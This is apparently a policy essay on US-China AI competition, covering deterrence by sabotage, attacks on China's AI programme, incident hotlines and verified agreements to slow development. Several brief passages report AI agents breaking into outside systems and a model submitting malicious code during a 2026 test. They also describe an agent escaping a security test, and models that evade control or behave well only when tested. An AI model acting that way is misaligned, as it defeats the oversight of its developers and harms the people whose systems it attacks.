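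Deterrence might not last, because developers will need fewer machines to reach a given level of ability as algorithms and chips improve, and they may be able to spread training across many small sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think deterrence could slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently. The extra time could go into safety research. But they also think deterrence could make AI less safe, because each state would want AI that helps it prevail over a powerful adversary, and training for that could encourage AI to seek power.

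Two of the RAND critics have since proposed the opposite of MAIM, which is to make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, while the United States disperses and defends its own systems, watches China closely and avoids falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Neither side would gain much from a surprise attack that couldn't cripple the other.

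Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives one country control over the others. In that case, governments following MAIM would risk war to prevent something that was not going to happen. But if a recursion can produce a sudden leap, resilience protects the leading project as well as the one behind it, and the country behind can no longer stop the leading project. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change leaders' calculations.

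### What the incidents of 2026 show

Several AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on two cases as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate rules meant to constrain them. One was a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July test by the UK AI Security Institute.

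The incidents give some support to the first premise of MAIM. If leading developers cannot always control the agents they have now, a foreign government has reason to worry about how they would handle a recursion. The incidents give much less support to the third premise, because breaking into a system is easier than disabling a frontier AI project for months, and neither incident was a state's attempt to do that. Testing the premise would require an attack that stopped a major training run and a record of how long the developer took to recover.

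The incidents also strengthen Wildeford and Delaney's point that AI could make attacks hard to attribute. A developer that discovered an intruder in its systems might now have to work out whether it was a Chinese operation, a criminal group or another company's runaway agent. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a saboteur can succeed anonymously, but a government that guessed wrong about who was responsible could retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

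The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is a harder problem for MAIM than either hack. People still took part in the work, so it fell short of the fully autonomous research that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a red line. Progress had accelerated without any single step giving China an obvious reason to act, which is how salami slicing would look from Beijing.

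## Attacking China's AI programme to keep a lead

Under MAIM, the fear of sabotage holds back both countries. The United States could instead use sabotage to hold back China alone. It would attack without waiting for China to cross a red line, and attack again each time Chinese developers recovered, while American development continued. The aim would be to keep any rival from reaching superintelligence first. By Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, the United States would be the aggressor, because it would be seeking the dominance that MAIM is meant to deter.

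### The case for acting first

This option's main attraction is that it doesn't need China's consent. A treaty works only if China signs it and complies, and a president who expects China to do neither has few other ways to gain time for safety work. Export controls act slowly because the chips China already has keep working.

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and its developers need 12 months to learn to control their most advanced systems. Taking that time would let China catch up, but if attacks delayed China by six months, the developers could take it and still be six months ahead. The attacks would also slow a Chinese project that might itself lose control of superintelligence. Both benefits depend on American developers spending the extra time on safety.

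In a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States leads in AI and attacks China's programme to keep that lead. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also writing in 2026, considers what Washington should do if China is about to get AGI first.

### Plan B

The AI Futures Project published "Plan B: Fight China" in July 2026 as a companion to *AI 2040*. The story goes roughly as follows.

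1. The president announces an international coalition, which China and Russia refuse to join, and declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first.
2. The government merges American AI development into one organisation, the Project, which answers to the president. Safety researchers report to it too.
3. The United States steps up cyberattacks on Chinese data centres and chipmaking equipment.
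4. The campaign escalates to physical attacks. American data centres become targets, and a blockade of Taiwan becomes a serious danger.
5. In 2031, analysts expect China to reach superintelligence by the end of the year. The president can either relax the limits on American AI and hand control to broadly superhuman systems, or go to war.

The paper would advise the president to reject both choices and look for a better plan. It ranks even a well-executed Plan B below an international deal (Plan A) or a longer stop (Plan S). It also treats Plan B as fragile, because if the government handles it badly, the result is an uncontrolled race (Plan D) with sabotage added.

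The AI Futures Project estimates that Plan B would delay China by tens of percent at best. If China needed another 24 months to reach superintelligence, a 30% delay would add about seven. In the project's main scenario, a deal delays superintelligence by ten years. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenarios, lists a third world war and AI that nobody can control among five huge problems with racing. Plan B makes such a war more likely, and it addresses the control problem only if about seven months is enough time to solve it.

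The scenario is not evidence, and it was written by people who prefer a deal. Someone who expected sabotage to delay China by three years could write one in which the Project finishes its safety work and the president never faces the final choice. But the sabotage would still have to continue for years. A campaign that ran until 2031 would have to survive the 2028 election, and a new president who called it off would face an angry China with its AI programme still running.

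### Strikes if China is about to be first

Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) assumes, without predicting a date, that AGI is imminent or already exists. It examines what Washington and Beijing would do in four phases: when both are pursuing AGI, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, accepts that the United States is ahead but thinks a surprise breakthrough could put China in front. In that case, he thinks Washington should consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before it is finished.

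Of these options, he calls strikes the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. Cyberattacks, by contrast, "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", he writes in a passage quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. His formal recommendation is milder than the headlines about it. He wants the government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene, and to open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. At an online event in September, he added that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such actions.

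Critics objected even to planning for strikes. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said that attacking data centres over how China might one day use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between nuclear powers. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) repeated the charge of recklessness in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which accuses the study of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and of pushing technological competition towards a hot war.

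Stokes's own analysis supports part of Hartung's objection. He warns that AGI may not arrive as a single event and that outsiders may not be able to observe it, so a president might never get clear evidence that China was close. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which it might fail to do. If he is right, the United States could often wait and respond to what China did with the technology. Waiting is much harder to defend if AGI leads to superintelligence within months.

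Theft would let the United States catch up without destroying anything in China. Stokes recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, and thinks China's own record of alleged theft would justify it. But he notes that American intelligence agencies have "not been organised for espionage to gather technological secrets for decades", so they would need to start preparing well before a crisis.

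*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario from exercises at the RAND Corporation in which participants faced an acute national security crisis that was also a sign of where AI was heading. In a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser, participants who expected a first-mover advantage from AGI wanted a more aggressive response. This suggests that in a real crisis, advisers with the same intelligence about a Chinese project might disagree about whether to attack or wait.

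### How much time sabotage buys

Stuxnet is the best-documented attempt to slow a state's strategic programme with a cyberweapon. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. In late 2009 and early 2010 it damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Iran replaced them within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Obama administration officials estimated that the wider sabotage effort had set Iran back 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted that the delay was that long.

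Even the delay that officials claimed for Iran was short compared with the decades its nuclear programme had already lasted. The same delay would matter far more in AI. On METR's current trend, the length of task that AI can complete grows about thirtyfold in 18 months, and American models are probably less than 18 months ahead of Chinese ones. If sabotage could reliably delay Chinese AI by that long, the case for Plan B would be fairly strong.

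It is doubtful that cyberattacks could delay China's AI programme enough to preserve a US lead. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations and had only tactical uses. He expects AI to weaken the constraints that have limited these operations, some more than others. Defenders will also use AI, so better AI will not necessarily let attackers cause longer delays.

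Physical attacks can destroy more, but how long the damage lasts depends on how quickly China gets new chips. The table shows how long China would need to regain the compute it had before an attack, assuming its compute would otherwise double every six months.

| Share of compute destroyed | If new chips keep arriving as planned | If the attack cuts the supply of new chips by the same share |
|---|---|---|
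| 50% | 3.5 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 5.6 months | 20 months |
| 99% | 6 months | 40 months |

The figures in the middle column are so low because, at this rate of growth, China installs as many chips in the next six months as it has installed in total so far. The calculation assumes that buildings and electricity are ready for the new chips. If they are not, the delay is longer. Better algorithms would shorten every delay.

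China could also pool the compute that survived an attack. If its largest developer had a quarter of the country's compute, and an attack destroyed three-quarters of the total, the government could merge all the developers into one project that had as much compute as the largest developer had before. The attack would still slow commercial AI, and researchers would run fewer experiments, but the leading training run could go ahead.

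A limited attack would therefore gain the United States a few months. To gain years, it would have to damage much of China's chip industry and keep it from recovering, which Beijing could hardly distinguish from the start of a general war. Plan B's estimate of tens of percent at best falls between the two. The president in that story still has to choose between war and handing control to AI.

An attack could also make China work harder on advanced AI. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a much larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. CNAS finds that AGI is not yet the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley. A campaign against Chinese data centres could persuade Beijing to adopt that aim.

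### Retaliation

China could respond to a cyberattack with its own. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls China the world's most prolific state hacker. In a July 2026 exercise at CSIS, members of two House committees played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. A sabotage campaign modelled on Plan B would involve many cyberattacks, and each would give China another chance to identify the attacker and another reason to respond. The risk of large-scale retaliation would therefore grow with each attack, although Stokes may be right that the first would not provoke it.

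The two countries would start more evenly matched if China retaliated physically. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. If the United States bombed Chinese data centres, American ones would lose that protection. The institute also warns that much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen very large data-centre campuses.

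American data centres abroad are more exposed. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that such sites are hard to hide and physically vulnerable. China has much greater means than Iran. It could damage American computing capacity in Abu Dhabi, for example, without striking American territory, though it would also be attacking a trading partner.

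Taiwan is the most serious vulnerability. Export controls already keep most of TSMC's advanced chips from China, so a blockade of the island would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. Suppose the United States has eight times China's compute, which is an 18-month lead if compute doubles every six months. A blockade that stopped all American growth for a year while Chinese compute kept doubling would reduce the ratio to two and the lead to six months. Attacks on Chinese chip factories might preserve the lead by slowing China as well, but the United States would then need to win an exchange of attacks on industry with the world's largest manufacturer.

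If each side delayed the other by the same amount, the American lead would not grow. The world would still have more time before superintelligence, which could help if researchers used that time for safety work. In a war, though, both governments would have strong reasons to put their remaining chips to military use.

The nuclear danger exists at every stage. China might mistake an attack on its computing infrastructure for the start of an attack on its military command systems. Under Plan B, the United States would have to run this risk before winning the race, when it could not yet rely on superintelligence to protect it from retaliation.

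### What happens to a later deal

Sabotage could prevent agreements that the United States might want later. Inspectors checking compliance would need to know where China's data centres are and what they do, and after a bombing campaign Beijing would see a list of those sites as a list of targets. Chinese leaders would also have more reason to hide or disperse their projects, which would make any agreement harder to verify.

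Iran's record suggests that a country's response depends heavily on the kind of attack. Stuxnet, which covertly sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, came to light in 2010. Five years later Iran accepted a nuclear agreement with extensive inspections, so the sabotage did not rule out diplomacy and may have gained time for it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had been inspecting them. Iran was much weaker than China and under heavy sanctions in 2015, so its willingness to negotiate after Stuxnet is only weak evidence that Beijing would do the same.

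The early, covert part of Plan B might therefore leave a deal possible, but it would probably buy the least time. If the president then moved to physical attacks to gain more time, it would be much harder to follow the paper's advice for 2031, which is to look for something better than handoff or war. The obvious alternative is an agreement with China, but by then American forces would have been attacking Chinese data centres for some time.

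## Talks, incident channels and parallel safety work

The United States and China can warn each other about AI accidents without agreeing to slow down. People who favour this approach accept that the two countries will keep competing, and they look for dangers that both want to avoid. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that American models had found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. A criminal could use a poorly safeguarded Chinese model to attack an American bank even if the United States kept its lead over China.

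### What the measures do

An incident channel is a standing line that one government can use to tell the other about a serious AI accident. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a security test and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company, much as agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026. Chinese investigators trace the attack to the United States but can't tell whether Cyber Command ordered it. With a channel, Washington could explain within hours that it was an accident, describe how the agent operates and report when the company has shut it down. CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that the two powers could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, but technical evidence and a record of truthful warnings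 would make it more credible.

The channel would help less with open models. An American developer can cut off an agent that runs on its own servers, but a Chinese developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In that case, a warning would only give defenders time to prepare.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from IAPS, the think tank where Delaney works, proposes four functions for such a dialogue: shared definitions of risks and incidents, routine exchange of information, procedures for notification, and joint review afterwards. The definitions matter most at the start, because if the two governments disagree about what counts as a loss of control, one may stay silent about an event that the other would consider an emergency.

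Exchanging testing methods is meant to make both countries' models safer. Developers test, for example, whether a model can help someone design a pathogen or evade its operator's control. If American researchers found a better way to detect a model that behaves well only during tests, Chinese developers could use that method on their own models without either side having to show the other a model.

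A shared rule that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons guards against errors that happen too fast for anyone to correct. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. A fully automatic system might have recommended or begun a launch. The rule requires little trust because, although neither the United States nor China can check the other's command software, neither wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. But it leaves a large gap, because AI could still analyse the warning data and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation.

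### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI and met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing political and foreign-policy officials. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, says in the same article that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

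The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. It didn't at first, and direct official engagement on AI safety stayed frozen for two years after Geneva, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

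Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May 2026 to restart the intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May without giving an agenda (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation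 On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't limited to systems far more capable than humans. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Beijing's text used only "AI". The difference in names is mostly harmless, but having separate texts could cause more trouble if the governments later disagree about which incidents they promised to report.

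ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed their militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. Three days after the visit, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had given up its broad approach to AI governance for a narrower American one focused on safety and warnings. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global governance, but that China was willing to keep talking with the United States (Sputnik's Chinese service).

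Holding the first session inside the trade talks is risky because the officials who argue about tariffs and rare earths are also partly responsible for AI safety. A trade dispute could interrupt the AI safety talks as well as the trade talks.

### The November agenda and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and he confirmed the plan to set up a direct channel for serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

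The agenda discussed in Chinese state media was more demanding. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the two sides first define "major risk" and serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents each must report, how quickly and in what detail, and on the consequences of failing to report one. Bessent mentioned no such consequences. The commentary also called for more countries to have a voice.

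Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, although Bessent didn't define "major". The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions.

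It is unclear whether the dialogue held a session in November. Neither Bessent's account of the summit nor the Chinese one mentions a session, and on 24 November Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the next one was still due that month. He argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Officials had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

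### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest case for modest goals in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He argues that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, and that each country should instead make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". The most important decisions would be domestic, and talks would help each side make them well.

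Talks would spread useful knowledge, since American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models and Chinese officials have more experience with regulation. China requires companies to register and test models, and it has rules for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from China's systems for registration, testing and technical standards, though he doesn't want it to copy Chinese censorship.

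Talks would also let each government see what the other is doing about safety. Without that information, leaders will tend to assume that their rival is ignoring the dangers in order to win. Sheehan wants talks to build confidence that the other side understands the risks, rather than confidence in its intentions. American officials wouldn't have to take Chinese promises on trust. They could ask detailed questions about how Chinese testers look for a dangerous ability, and the answers would show whether anyone has thought seriously about it.

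This would ease the race only if the answers were reassuring. If American officials learned that a Chinese developer barely tested its models, they might fear an accident more and still have no way to prevent it. Chinese officials might have similar worries about a US president who calls AI companies' safety concerns a hoax. Parallel work also depends on both governments wanting to do it, so it adds little where domestic politics blocks safety rules. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

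### Unofficial dialogues and wider agreements

Scholars and former officials have continued to talk during periods when their governments did not. CISS and the Brookings Institution began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, in which participants can explore ideas without committing their governments. According to CISS, the thirteenth round took place in Dubai in November 2025 with more than 30 participants, including the former US defence official Colin Kahl. They worked through specific scenarios to sort AI risks into tiers and compare what each side means by "loss of control". A year later, the Chinese commentary called for officials to settle the same definitions.

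A separate group convened by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone. Experts reach agreement more easily than governments because they give nothing up by agreeing. But officials who adopt the experts' definitions can save months of negotiation.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed using the official dialogue to prepare for verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement. Technical experts could start this work before their leaders decide whether they want limits. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, urged officials to discuss the pace of AI development itself. These proposals would make the talks more useful if AI advances quickly, but they could also confirm each side's suspicion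 that the other wants to slow it down.

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. The American position is an obstacle, since in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China would rather work through the UN. The part on reporting incidents may have the best chance, since the United States and China have already accepted the idea between themselves.

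### Empty talk, leaks and delay

Sceptics who expect the talks to be empty can point to Geneva, the two-year freeze and a channel with no publicly known staff. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. A government can also use talks with China as an excuse for not regulating AI at home. In their favour, the talks take few resources, and if Bessent's account is right, a narrow statement about nuclear weapons grew within two years into a broader one about military force. Neither statement has yet visibly changed how either military uses AI.

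Leaks are a more practical problem, because a good test for whether a model can design a pathogen also gives a developer a way to measure progress toward that ability. Sheehan would share only methods that improve safety much more than capability. He would share one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, so officials would have to rely on judgement, and he suggests discussing only general approaches to testing when the details are too risky. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials also expect the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, so both delegations have a reason to say little.

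The fear that China will use talks to slow America is weaker while the talks set no limits on AI development, because American companies can keep training models while officials compare tests. The risk would grow if China offered safety measures in return for chips. Sheehan thinks the United States should refuse such a trade, because he doubts that a government will do safety work well if it agrees to it only as a half-hearted concession.

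### Whether anyone would answer

Some commentators compare the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, an important letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The two governments opened a direct teleprinter link the next year. That link has a better record than the channels between Washington and Beijing.

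| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| Six-Day War, 1967 | President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that American aircraft near the fighting were going to help a damaged US ship |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | President Carter protested over the hotline, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied with a misleading account of the invasion |
| Collision of a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter, 2001 | Chinese officials did not take the American embassy's calls for hours |
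| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between defence chiefs after an American jet shot the balloon down |

The 1967 message worked because it explained a movement that Soviet forces could see and might have misread. An AI alert would often have the same purpose. The 1979 exchange shows that the other side can still lie over a working line.

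China's silences had causes that better equipment would not fix. Chinese officials often lack the authority to respond before senior leaders settle on a position. Beijing has also long suspected that crisis channels encourage American forces to take more risks near its coast. That suspicion applies less to a runaway agent, which neither government sent, but a delay of hours, like China's in 2001, could do more harm because the agent might copy itself to many servers in that time.

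Threats of sabotage would make honest alerts less likely. If each country had threatened to disrupt a rival's dangerous AI project, a government that reported losing control of an experiment would give its rival a reason to attack.

Regular use would help with some of this. Operators in Washington and Moscow tested their link every hour, and from 1988 the two countries ran risk reduction centres that exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile launches. An AI channel could carry weekly reports of minor incidents, which would keep trained staff always on duty and sure of what they could say without asking their leaders. If Beijing or Washington stopped answering them, the other would find out before it had an emergency to report.

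## A verified agreement to slow or halt development

An agreement on limits, unlike an incident channel, would restrict what both countries can build. Each would have to give up something valuable, and neither is likely to do so unless it can check that the other has done the same.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help make such limits possible. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed. The software developer Simon Willison named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei among them. The signatories warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's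 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

They wanted the ability to slow down but left open when to use it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that "pacing" could mean many policies and suggests one definition, in which governments would set thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to cause severe harm. A company that crossed one would have incentives to shift chips and staff to serving customers or to safety work. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than today under such a rule. Other proposals go much further.

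### Three designs

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI improve but prohibit intelligence explosions. Companies in both countries would keep training models in monitored data centres, below a ceiling on capability that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause when AI roughly matched the best human experts and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Around 2040, once governments trusted the results, they would give AI the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would follow.

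The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop progress by limiting the FLOP, or total number of arithmetic operations, used to train a model. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so companies could no longer train a model with that much computation. People could keep using existing models.

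Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, reject both approaches. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something else, but one that gives up frontier AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. They point out that a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could end the race by sharing it. But either country might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. They therefore propose merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a lab with enough talent and compute to stay ahead of everyone else. Each country would get its own version of the lab's model and about half the compute for running it.

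| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Intelligence explosions, and models above a rising ceiling | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research toward superintelligence | Nothing |
| Who enforces it | Each government at home, with rivals able to inspect and to destroy new data centres | A coalition under a US-Chinese council, using sanctions and, if they fail, disruption | Nobody, though both governments fund the laboratory |
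| Who keeps the lead | Nobody, because Chinese companies catch up | Nobody, because the US gives up its lead | Both countries together |
| How it ends | Handover to trusted AI around 2040 | When experts agree that superintelligence can be made safe, perhaps after decades | No planned end |

The joint laboratory would need much of the same verification, although it looks the least demanding. Each country would have to know that the other was not secretly running a better project, and they would have to count chips to divide compute equally. It would also be hard to win support for an equal split in Washington. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI compute just before a deal and China has 8%. An equal split of their combined total would give each 44%, so the United States would lose nearly half of its share.

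The choice between slowing and halting depends largely on whether expert-level AI can do alignment research that people can trust. Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, expects people working with such AI to settle on wrong answers. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Soares still sees some hope in the plan, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. Scher and colleagues would stop early because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take much more intrusive monitoring.

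Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told 80,000 Hours that his main objection to a halt is that it would not last. He also wants the monitored projects to keep advancing so that no secret project can overtake them.

### How verification would work

Governments would start by tracking new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Inspectors from both countries could count the chips leaving each factory and check that they went to licensed buyers.

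The next step is to inventory the chips already in use. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through sales records, electricity use, tips from employees and short-notice inspections. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the AI Futures Project expects this search to find 98.5% of existing chips.

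Smuggled chips make that figure look optimistic for China. In the scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029. If China had 8% of it, the missing 1.5% of China's share would equal 240,000 H100s. Smugglers may have brought in 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, although many will have worn out by 2029. CNAS (2025) describes sellers who relabelled their shipments as tea or toys, and one order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

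Kokotajlo fears that smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides want. Beijing might honestly report that it could not find some of its chips, and Washington would suspect a secret project. To avoid this, he says, it matters more that China knows where its chips are than that the United States does.

Both governments would then move their chips into licensed data centres, which the AI Futures Project calls "whitesites". Monitoring devices there would show whether the chips were training a model or serving users. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while smaller groups can serve users separately. A chip's response time could also help verify its location. If a chip replies to a server within a millisecond, it must be less than about 150 kilometres from that server, because no signal travels faster than light.

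Plan A estimates that the verification technology could be ready in one to two years. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and thinks the technology would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates assume that engineers can build devices that a determined government cannot fool. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as behind schedule or not started.

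MIRI's draft would allow no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small business or university laboratory could therefore keep some chips but could not train a forbidden model quickly.

Inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the devices. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access at first. Kokotajlo worries that a company could do a lot between monthly visits, so Plan A would also have research data centres publish their activity as it happens. Rival companies and academics could then look for dangerous work that officials had missed, but customers' conversations would stay private.

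The last step is to limit research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. MIRI's draft would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence but allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Under Plan A, companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and regulators would decide which were too dangerous to use.

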